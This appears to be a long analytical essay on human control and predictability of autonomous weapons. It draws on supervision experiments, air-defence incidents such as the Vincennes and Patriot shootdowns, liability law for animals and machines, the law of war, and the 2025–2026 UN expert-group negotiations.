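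Overall, the students correctly predicted the outcome of the AI's landings a little over 58% of the time. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had predicted success for every landing. Their judgement therefore added little, although always predicting success would be useless for control because it would catch no failures.

The students also failed to notice that the AI was harder to predict, and on average they believed they had predicted both players equally well. Their estimate for the AI was close to the truth and their estimate for the human was slightly too low, so they were not generally overconfident. However, the better players were more confident than the others, although they were no better at predicting. A student whose own success rate was ten percentage points higher estimated his prediction accuracy about two points higher. An army that chose its best pilots to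 supervise autonomous aircraft might therefore get supervisors who were more confident but no better at predicting what the aircraft would do.

The participants were students with an hour's experience of a simple game, and they got no feedback on their predictions. Trained crews who work with one weapon for years might do much better. The experiment also used an AI that failed 40% of its landings, while any weapon an army deploys should fail far less often.

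### Why a dependable machine may get poor supervision

Rare failures make a supervisor's task harder. The students recognised 54% of the AI's failures when they knew it was flying, but they also expected failure in 38% of its successful landings. Suppose an operator with the same skill supervises a weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses, and stops every attack he expects to fail. In 1,000 attacks, he will stop about 380 that would have succeeded and have roughly an even chance of stopping the one that would have failed. On average, he will stop about 700 successful attacks for each failure he prevents.

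No army would tolerate this, and the operator would soon learn to let nearly everything through. He would usually be right to do so, and his superiors would have little reason to complain until an accident happened. A 54% chance of recognising a failure is therefore close to useless if the operator cannot act on his suspicions without making the weapon unusable. To raise *c*, he must be able to tell failures from successes much more reliably.

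People may catch an even smaller share of failures because of automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output and no longer looking for its mistakes. In an experiment described second-hand in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Those helped by a high-quality AI spent less effort on each application and made worse decisions than those helped by a lower-quality one. This evidence deserves only modest weight because the account is second-hand and recruiters are not soldiers. But the same pattern appears with the Patriot, where confidence in the software led the Army to give less training to the people meant to check it.

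Kandul and colleagues suggest an opposite effect, in which supervisors of an AI that rarely makes mistakes concentrate on finding the few that remain. That could happen if the supervisors' only job were to find mistakes and they practised on realistic ones. The Patriot crews' training gave them little practice at finding false alarms.

If attention does fall as reliability rises, the central argument has a serious problem. Suppose a weapon fails once in 100 uses and its operators catch 60% of the failures, so that wrongful harm occurs once in 250 uses. Engineers then halve the failure rate to one in 200. If the operators relax and catch only 20% of the failures, wrongful harm still occurs once in 250 uses. The catch rates are invented, but the example shows why an army that measures a weapon again after every improvement cannot assume that its old figure for the operators still holds.

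The argument may still be right about how many failures people need to catch, but people may not catch that many. A highly reliable weapon might still fail too often for an army to leave it unsupervised, yet so rarely that a bored operator misses the failures.

### What training, design and time can restore

The Vincennes case is also some of the best evidence that human judgement can work. Another American warship, the USS Sides, was nearby and had the same radar data. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The specialists on board identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. A competent crew could therefore judge the aircraft correctly, though the Sides did not have Aegis.

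After the disaster, the US Navy sensibly spent seven years on research and changed Aegis's displays to remove obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts give no figures for how much this reduced mistakes, and some specialists still doubt that even the best-trained crew could handle so much data under stress. A clearer display would also not have saved the Tornado, because the system had classified it wrongly. Other changes give operators new information. Thales, which makes the short-range Crotale system, has added an infrared camera and claims that operators can now see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera helps because it is independent of the radar.

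In the Zurich experiment, students who landed the ship well were no better at forecasting what the AI would do, so operators probably need practice at predicting the particular machine they supervise, with feedback after each prediction. Wood's proposal to train soldiers as handlers of one system would provide this. The Army lengthened Patriot crews' training after 2003, but only slightly and without substantially changing its form. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but not a complete solution.

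More time would also have helped in 2003, since the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile. But waiting can be fatal when the threat is real. In May 1987 the captain of the USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour and decided not to engage it. The jet hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, which made captains more willing to fire, and a year later the Vincennes destroyed the airliner.

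The Patriot's operators faced the same dilemma after the shootdowns. New rules required crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before engaging. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, said that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. An extra human check can therefore block almost all attacks along with the wrongful ones, which is acceptable only if the people the weapon defends can do without it.

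Designers can sometimes give crews more time to decide by detecting threats from further away, as Aegis's long-range radar was meant to do. The Vincennes lost that advantage by operating close to an airfield that served both civilian and military aircraft. When a crew will have only seconds, the useful human decisions are the earlier ones about where to station the weapon, which flight paths to protect, and how narrowly to define what it may treat as a missile.

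## How does existing law tie the use of dangerous things to control?

Lawyers had to decide who is liable for dangerous things that act by themselves, such as animals, long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, liable for any damage it does, however careful the keeper was, with only a few exceptions, such as when the damage was wholly the victim's fault. The Act counts a species as dangerous if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. An undomesticated species that seldom does damage also qualifies if any damage it does is likely to be severe.

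The rule for dogs and other ordinary animals is narrower. The keeper is liable without fault only if the animal was likely to do that kind of damage unless restrained, or the damage was likely to be severe. The danger must also come from a trait that is unusual in the species or appears only in particular circumstances, and the keeper must have known about it. An owner who doesn't know that his dog bites is therefore better off than one who does, although the victim may still be able to sue him for carelessness. This is in tension with the central argument of the previous sections, that people who know less about a thing should take more care with it.

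French law is stricter about animals. Under Article 1243 of the *Code civil*, an animal's owner or user is liable for the damage it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. According to teaching notes from UNJF, a French online law school, the owner or user can avoid liability only by showing *force majeure* (roughly, an event that nobody could foresee or resist) or a comparable act by the victim or someone else.

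French law also makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody. According to a case note on mafr.fr, judges removed the need to prove fault in the Jand'heur case, which involved a lorry, because machines were causing so many accidents and victims found fault very hard to prove. Some lawyers proposed limiting the rule to dangerous things, but according to UNJF others thought the limit unworkable.

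In French law, control decides who has custody of a thing. In the Franck case of 1941, a thief stole a doctor's car and caused a death with it. The court held that the doctor no longer had custody because he had been deprived of the "use, direction and control" of his car. Under England's *Animals Act 1971*, by contrast, the owner of a stolen tiger is still its keeper. In another French case, which the University of Texas School of Law has published in translation, a state shipping service had custody of the ship *Lamoricière* because it had kept the use and control of her, even though the captain had power over what happened on board.

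### Paying for lost control and having to keep it

These rules mainly determine who pays for harm. A keeper may be liable even if he never loses control of the animal, and a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press gives the example of an elephant that stumbles and damages something. Liability encourages control only if control costs the keeper less than the damages he would expect to pay. If a tiger has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping each year and would do £100,000 of damage, liability costs its keeper an average of £1,000 a year. He would save money by buying a fence that prevents escapes if it cost £500 a year, but not if it cost £1,500.

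Other rules require control. Delebecque reports that in 2014 a French criminal court found a dog owner negligent for letting his dog out uncontrolled and off the lead. French criminal law also punishes keepers who let potentially dangerous animals stray. In England, people must take reasonable care to stop their animals straying onto a road, though someone with a right to graze animals on unfenced common land does not breach this duty merely by putting them there.

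The difference matters in war because armies generally do not have to pay for civilian deaths that the law permits. An army therefore has less financial reason than a tiger's keeper to prevent harm, so civilians depend more on rules about what soldiers must do.

### What lawyers mean by "control"

A rule that requires control must also define it. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, argues that the word "control" has too many meanings to be useful by itself. For example, a commander is responsible for his subordinates' war crimes only if he had "effective control" over them, while international courts have disagreed about how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for the group's actions.

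Smith also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it. Two road traffic treaties require that drivers "at all times be able to control their vehicles". Governments amended one of them to allow automated systems that meet international vehicle standards or that the driver can override or switch off. A driver can therefore satisfy the treaty without steering. Similarly, a weapon operator who is "on the loop" can intervene but might never do so.

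People also use "control" to mean both restraining a thing and taking command of it. Smith illustrates the difficulty with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. The 2008 treaty that bans them exempts some weapons if, among other conditions, each bomb detects and engages a single target and destroys or deactivates itself electronically. The pilot cannot make these bombs less selective. One could describe their use as a human attack that a machine restricts or as a machine choosing its own targets, and Smith says the same about the Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars. A careless rule in favour of human control might therefore prohibit devices that spare civilians. Smith cites an account of how the US Strategic Air Command, early in the Cold War, resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because they might make the weapons harder to use.

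### The one-hour mine

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 explicitly ties the use of naval mines to human control. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them "ceases to control them" (US State Department text). Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

The treaty gives no reason for allowing an hour, but its preamble mentions protecting peaceful shipping, and the area a drifting mine could be in grows quickly with time. A mine that drifts at up to two knots in an unknown direction could be anywhere within two nautical miles of its starting point after an hour, an area of about 13 square nautical miles. After a day, the area is about 7,200 square nautical miles. The mine will explode just as reliably when a ship touches it, but the person who laid it can no longer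 say whose ship that is likely to be.

The delegates accepted that people would lose control of these mines and limited how long the danger could last afterwards, with a mechanism inside the mine to enforce the limit. The convention is therefore a good precedent for the time limits that Wood and others recommend, but a poor one for a duty to supervise weapons until they strike. It also leaves unclear when someone "ceases to control" a drifting mine. Since people can hardly steer such a mine, they presumably control it while they are close enough to watch it and warn or protect other ships.

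An anchored mine stays where its owner put it, and the convention allows it to remain dangerous for longer than an unanchored one. The owner must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and try to make the mine harmless within a limited time. If he stops watching it, he must tell shipowners where the danger is as soon as military needs permit. Warnings can therefore replace surveillance, which makes sense only because the mine's position is predictable. Another article forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to intercept commercial shipping. This rule addresses intended harm, which making mines more predictable would not prevent.

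The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it, and it excuses countries without suitable mines from some duties until they can convert their stock. According to the abstract of *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907 and effectively excludes modern influence mines, which can explode without a ship touching them. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because of their general practice.

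### What Additional Protocol I assumes

The main modern rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects he cannot limit as the Protocol requires. An argument from this article to human control might run as follows:

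1. An attacker must direct his weapon at a military objective and limit its effects.
2. He can do this only if he can foresee, within bounds, what the weapon will strike and how far its effects will spread.
3. So he may not use a weapon whose effects he cannot foresee well enough.
4. So a human must control the weapon throughout the attack.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth needs the further premise that only a human, acting during the attack, can keep the effects within bounds. This is sometimes true, but not of a grenade or of an anti-tank weapon that can reach only enemy tanks. The bounds also depend on where the weapon is used. According to Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can use it in a way that separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. A weapon too erratic for a city may therefore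 be lawful on an empty stretch of sea.

Nuclear weapons show the difference between controlling a weapon and limiting its effects. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, says that the idea of humans controlling a weapon's effects is deeply embedded in the law of war. She cites the International Court of Justice, which called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules against indiscriminate harm and unnecessary suffering because nobody can contain their destructive power in space or time. People control the launch of nuclear weapons very tightly, but the court was concerned with what happens after launch, and having a human approve every launch would not remove that concern.

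The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The attacker therefore has to forecast both. Suppose one missile will certainly kill two civilians, while another will kill nobody in 99 launches out of 100 but 200 civilians in the hundredth. Both average two deaths per launch. A commander can judge whether using the second missile is proportionate only if he knows how it fails, because otherwise he has no estimate of civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

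Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to check that their targets are lawful, and to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. This supports human involvement better than Article 51(4) does, because a missile cannot plan or decide anything in the sense that makes someone legally responsible. But the article does not settle how often a person must decide. That depends on what counts as one attack. When a weapon is launched to destroy every tank in a grid square, one human judgment before launch may be enough if the launch is a single attack, but someone has to make a judgment about every tank if each strike is a separate attack. Roff and Moyes take the stricter view, because they fear that commanders who decide only on whole campaigns would lose track of conditions on the battlefield.

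Another part of Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This implies a duty to keep watching, with the means to cancel, only if one adds that watching is feasible and would help. The rule does seem to presuppose a supervisor, since an attacker who has stopped watching can't notice either problem. But a soldier cannot stop a grenade in flight, and Crootof borrows the reply that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

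The best candidate for that extra premise is the duty, also in Article 57, to take constant care to spare civilians. David Akerson, whom Hua discusses, argues that replacing people with robots breaks the link between the army that owes this duty and its ability to carry it out. The word "constant" suggests that care should continue after launch, but Hua finds little guidance on what the duty requires. In the Tallinn Manual, legal experts who considered the duty for cyber operations said that everyone involved must remain sensitive to the effects of their activities throughout. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia described the obligation to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". An army might show constant care by watching a video feed, or by sending only weapons that switch themselves off after ten minutes.

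Article 36 applies even earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". To do this, reviewers need to predict how the weapon will behave in those circumstances, and test results support predictions only for conditions like those in the tests. If the evidence is too weak, reviewers would naturally reject the weapon or restrict its use. They could also require a supervisor, but they would first need evidence that supervisors can catch the weapon's failures, and that evidence is poor for some air defence systems. If a weapon keeps learning in service, the state also has to decide when a new version needs a new review.

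### Predictability, diligence and learning weapons

Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement these rules require of weapons that learn. Hua compares Roff and Moyes's position with those of Peter Margulies and Alan Schuller, and then goes further than any of them.

| | Must a human approve each attack? | Must anyone be able to intervene later? |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Yes | Yes, though another system may do it |
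| Margulies | Not always, but the weapon must be able to ask for review in riskier places, such as cities | Yes, a human must be able to override it at any time |
| Schuller | No, if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law | No, on the same condition |
| Hua | No, on the same condition | No, and an override may even be wrong if it leads to more civilian harm |

Schuller's test resembles Wood's view that people can exercise control before launch. Schuller accepts programming as a form of control and recommends limiting what a weapon can physically destroy. His test requires only legally relevant behaviour to be predictable, so a missile's exact route may be uncertain as long as its choice of targets is predictable. He also says that people must never delegate so much to a computer that they can no longer ensure the weapon meets the standard. He rejects near-certainty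 as unattainable, and fears that a standard below reasonable predictability would encourage operators to blame computers for violations.

"Reasonable" is a familiar standard in law, but Schuller doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so an army applying the test knows what to measure but has to judge how much risk is tolerable. If testing shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a lawyer has to decide whether that makes compliance reasonably predictable, and might well answer differently for a warship at sea than for a car in a city.

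Margulies calls his standard "dynamic diligence" because the amount of human involvement rises and falls with the danger. He developed it as a form of command responsibility that treats the weapon as a subordinate. He thinks that human approval may not be feasible when a weapon has to react very quickly, and that the law does not require people to intervene if the weapon would do the job as well or better. He calls it "an empirical question" whether human input protects civilians or endangers them. The history of air defence supports him, since human judgement failed on the USS Vincennes and worked on the USS Sides.

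Hua argues that weapons using machine learning might one day comply with the law better if nobody has to approve their attacks. They could process far more intelligence than a person, and faster. A supervisor might not be able to spot a mistake in a process he cannot follow, and an explanation from the machine could arrive too late or leave out something important. Hua also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found moves that went against human convention. A learning weapon might similarly find an unusual way to spare civilians, which a supervisor would reject because it looked wrong. Hua calls this kind of rejection "reverse automation bias".

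In Hua's example, a weapon is set to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians, and a supervisor overrides it in favour of target Y, which looks more lawful. Hua then writes that striking Y would kill fewer than ten, which would make the supervisor right. She presumably meant more than ten, because the argument works only in that case. With that correction, the example shows that an override can defeat the purpose of constant care.

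It does not show that such weapons exist or how an army would recognise one. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as it needed, under fixed rules, and the winner was always known. A weapon cannot be trained on real wars in this way, and nobody may ever find out how many civilians would have died if it had struck a different target. Hua acknowledges that a system able to handle every eventuality could require "impossibly" large datasets. An army therefore needs strong evidence before it removes the override, and that evidence is hardest to get for systems that change in the field. Hua's condition that compliance must be reasonably predictable would probably exclude most of the weapons she has in mind, at least for now.

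She also thinks that Schuller asks too little. If engineers can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, she argues, the principle of military necessity obliges them to do so, because it permits no more harm than a legitimate military purpose requires. She calls this standard "optimal predictability". The name is confusing, because the more predictable weapon is not always the less harmful one. Suppose weapon A kills three civilians in every attack, while weapon B kills ten in one attack out of ten and none in the others, for an average of one. Her argument from necessity favours B, which is less predictable but does less harm on average, as long as its effects are predictable enough to be lawful.

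Her most practical suggestion is that armies test learning weapons with many different operators and in different terrain and weather. Schuller's test concerns whether the machine will comply with the law, but when a human shares control, compliance depends on the human too. Operators may trust a machine when they should not and override it when it is right, and testing the machine alone reveals neither mistake.

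### Human control and the legal floor

Some lawyers believe that "meaningful human control" is already becoming a binding rule of customary law, because so many states support it and so few object. Crootof doubts that these states agree on what it means, since one may mean human approval of every action while another thinks that writing the original program is enough. She would still let the principle develop alongside the older rules on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering, whose limits are also unclear. If governments considered human control when reviewing new weapons, their decisions would gradually clarify what the principle requires.

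Crootof argues that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions set an "interpretative floor", so no interpretation of human control should weaken the protection they already give. More control often helps people follow these rules, for instance by giving them more chances to take precautions. But she criticises the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, for requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in each attack and be able to stop it quickly. If these conditions applied to all attacks, they would outlaw many ordinary weapons. They might also lead a commander to use a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile, which could endanger the crew and kill more civilians.

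This is a persuasive objection to any rule that requires control for its own sake. Crootof concludes that people should reject definitions that put human control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians". The hard cases are those in which reducing the risk to one group increases the risk to another. The permission that Patriot crews had to seek after 2003, for example, protected friendly pilots but left the people they were defending more exposed to missiles. An army might likewise protect civilians by keeping a human in the loop, but put its own troops at greater risk. The floor does not determine how an army should weigh these risks, although the duty to take feasible precautions may sometimes require soldiers to accept more risk.

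Human control would not solve every problem of accountability either. Crootof describes a well-trained, well-informed operator who launches a thoroughly tested weapon, which then does something unexpected that seriously violates the law. She thinks nobody would be criminally liable, because nobody acted wilfully. She proposes a law of "war torts", which would make states liable for such violations and allow victims to receive compensation. This would bring the law of war closer to the rules about tigers and lorries, because a state could owe money even if none of its soldiers had committed a crime. It would also give armies a financial reason to make their weapons more predictable.

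### The American directive

The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but its defence department has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the department as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department can change the directive without negotiating with other countries.

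*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* explains that the US government avoids the word "control" because it might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told the UN experts that an operator who controls every part of a weapon may exercise very little judgment if he only presses a button whenever the weapon recommends a strike. It added that people can also exercise judgment through automation. This is a fair criticism of crude rules that require a human in the loop, though it also suits a government that wants to avoid committing itself.

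The 2012 version of the directive relied heavily on testing. It required rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, both during development and in operational conditions, while the armed forces worked out training, tactics and procedures. It allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment, and permitted broader uses in special cases. It did not cover cyber operations. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* calls trust in a weapon's performance "indirect control", as opposed to the "direct control" of an operator who can override it.

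The directive also called for direct control when a weapon could not complete an engagement as its operators intended. The weapon was supposed to stop or request further input from them. This rule is close to the central argument because it increases human involvement when the machine becomes less dependable. It works only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong, so it would probably not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot's software mistook for a missile.

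## What have states agreed about predictability and human control?

Under the law of war, attackers are already expected to foresee and limit the effects of their weapons, but no treaty explains what this means for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Diplomats have discussed writing rules for such weapons since 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally three times before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In September 2026 the group adopted "elements" that could form the basis of a treaty. Its members agreed that people must exercise control and judgement over autonomous weapons, but they dropped an explicit requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable.

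### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons.

The central argument rules out weapons that people can neither predict nor supervise well enough, so the ban on unpredictable weapons follows from it. The ICRC sees this ban as a way to apply the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks.

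The ban on targeting people depends only partly on predictability. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. This is largely a claim about reliability. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but surrendering may take only a second and a sensor may not recognise it. If engineers built a weapon that dependably recognised surrender, this reason for the ban would be much weaker.

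The ICRC's other reasons would still apply. Police might use the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire the weapons, and greater reliability would make them more useful to criminals.

The ICRC's proposed clause covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers weapons whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

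The ICRC would let the remaining autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that recognised this bus perfectly could still strike it unlawfully, because recognising the bus does not establish how people are using it.

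The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* adds that the ICRC would limit the number of engagements, keep autonomous weapons out of densely populated areas and require effective human intervention. A cap on engagements limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it does not make the mistake less likely. If a weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks and may strike only twice, it can destroy at most two bulldozers. The cap is most valuable when the user does not know how often the weapon fails.

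### What changed between the drafts

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December 2025, deals with the effects of autonomous weapons and does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable". It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also recommends that those responsible for using the weapon be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately", for instance by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.

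The December draft also makes two recommendations about what happens after launch. The first is that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in good time, or that it should be able to destroy or disable itself. The second is that the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning in real time, without human intervention. The second recommendation would rule out the learning weapons that Wood left out of his argument.

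The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented this draft to observers in January, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists another working draft from June and two drafts of the final report, which the chair circulated on 7 July and 3 September. By July the text included the missing words. According to the ICRC's paper, it required states to ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The weapon also had to be explainable, so that people can understand why it produced a result, and traceable, so that they can reconstruct how it did so.

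The group formally adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock that afternoon and delegates finished early the next morning. AFP reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text and said that all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability had been removed. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and so had reason to stress what was removed, but it also listed what was kept.

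| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Draft of July 2026, according to the ICRC | Final report, according to Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Prohibits their use, and any use with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Keeps the prohibition on such effects | Includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply |
| Predictability and reliability | Uses neither word, but recommends that users can "adequately" anticipate effects | Requires both, along with traceability and explainability | Omits all four terms |
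| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed | Requires human judgement and control, with specific measures | Human control and judgement are required |
| Targets | Recommends a limit to "military objects" | No limit to objects that are military by nature, and no ban on targeting people | Not described |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons | Requires testing in realistic and varied conditions | Omits references to design and development |

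The ICRC wants autonomous weapons restricted to targets that are military by nature, and says that earlier drafts, including the December one, contained this restriction. But the December clause mentions only "military objects", which could include a house that soldiers are using. The December restriction may therefore have been weaker than the ICRC's paper suggests.

The prohibition on unforeseeable effects probably remained in the final report. It was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and delegates were still defending it under that number on 2 September. On the last afternoon, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those it understood as reflecting existing obligations. If the prohibition remained, states still accept that people must foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, even though they no longer use the word "predictable".

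### The dispute over "predictable"

Delegates who wanted to keep the word thought it stated the obvious. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones at the time, said that any responsible user or commander must care whether a weapon is predictable and reliable, and called the clause "ordinary common sense". Its statement is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), one of several unofficial, automatic transcripts of the session. Mexico argued that the terms provide a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru and Spain also wanted to keep them.

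The objections were mainly legal. No treaty on the law of war lists predictability as a separate requirement, and some states disputed what the terms meant. The United Arab Emirates had asked how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan therefore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently".

The dispute over the adverb "adequately" matters because a requirement that a weapon be "predictable" is hard to apply without a qualifier. A strict reading would prohibit every weapon, since even a rifle sometimes jams without warning, while a loose one would allow a weapon that usually does what its user expects. "Adequately" avoids both readings but leaves the threshold open, as the earlier model does with the tolerable rate of wrongful harm.

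Australia gave the most useful answer to this problem. It said that a weapon must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. "Adequately" then means well enough for those two purposes. A missile that sometimes mistakes a trawler for a warship might be predictable enough to use in a sea that its user knows has no fishing boats, but not in a busy strait. By the same test, a weapon must be more predictable and explainable if its user has little training, because he needs to be able to judge its likely effects himself.

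A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed dividing up the clause. Predictability is already implicit in the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm, because both presume that attackers can foresee the effects of their attacks. Other parts of the draft, such as those on testing and biased data, already dealt with reliability. Traceability was the least covered, and the speaker suggested adding that states should keep operational logs. Most of what the four words meant would then be covered elsewhere, even if delegates could not agree on the words themselves.

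The chair tried to save the clause by adding an explanation of what its terms required. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he told delegates he knew that some of them did not regard those terms as agreed under the law of war, but that many others attached great importance to the clause. The transcript also records that the United States thought the new draft's overall approach sound, but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. A clause on predictability would have trouble meeting that standard. The next day, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep the provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons. It later blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the final text, but did not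 say which state had objected to which words.

A commander who has to anticipate a weapon's effects still has to predict its behaviour, so removing the words does less damage than it seems to. But he may lose help from the people who built the weapon. He cannot work out for himself how often the software mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, or how it behaves in fog. The July draft required states to test for such things and to make sure that the targeting functions were dependable before anyone used them. Human Rights Watch says that the final report omits references to design and development as well as to reliability, so more of the burden falls on the person who launches the weapon.

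Legal reviews of new weapons offset part of this loss. But in its statement on the last afternoon, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph on these reviews to mean that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Those obligations are weaker for states outside Additional Protocol I.

### Control and constant supervision

Delegates also disagreed about word order. Earlier drafts had used "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgement". The United Nations transcript for 1 September records some of their reasons. Israel said that the old order could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates, although people can exercise judgement through its design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms were only one of the controls an army might need. Portugal had insisted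 that control must be inherently human, and Greece accepted the new order only because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgement".

The underlying question in this dispute was whether people may exercise all their control before launch. The chair had raised it in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by asking the group whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Canada answered that they could do so directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

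Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", giving the example of an air defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection to a universal rule, but a much weaker one to supervising a weapon that circles for hours, since its supervisor may have plenty of time to intervene.

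The ICRC told delegates that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It did not defend constant supervision, and said the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself. This is close to Wood's position, though the ICRC wants many of the limits set before launch to be compulsory.

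Delegates were more deeply divided over whether the limits should be compulsory. The ICRC regarded the draft's measures, such as restricting the area and duration of an attack, as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada thought that states should choose among the measures according to context, and denied that states were already obliged to take them or had to take all of them together. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make essential safeguards optional. It also feared that allowing "indirect" control might make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

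Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye gave its interpretation of the references to control and human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that they create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that weapons may act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect themselves, within limits that a human authorised beforehand.

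Türkiye's statement binds nobody else, but Türkiye and the ICRC both derive the need for control over effects from existing rules, and both accept that direct control is not always necessary. However, the ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law, while Türkiye said that the group's work should not be the basis for any binding instrument.

### How much human involvement the wording supports

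The agreed wording supports a fairly strong duty to exercise judgement before an attack, but only a weak duty to supervise the attack once it begins. Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon into grid square D-14 for an hour, after checking that nobody is farming or building there. He probably satisfies the wording even if nobody watches the attack, because he has considered the likely effects and limited them. If he instead launches the weapon for nine hours over countryside he knows nothing about, he cannot anticipate what it will strike, so the prohibition on unforeseeable effects should rule out the attack.

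Many real attacks will fall between these two, and the wording gives little guidance on them. Even the measures that the ICRC considered a minimum do not specify a maximum area or duration. A government that wanted to let a weapon search for nine hours could say that its intelligence was good enough, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove. Logs would help, but the case for requiring them is weaker because the wording does not mention traceability.

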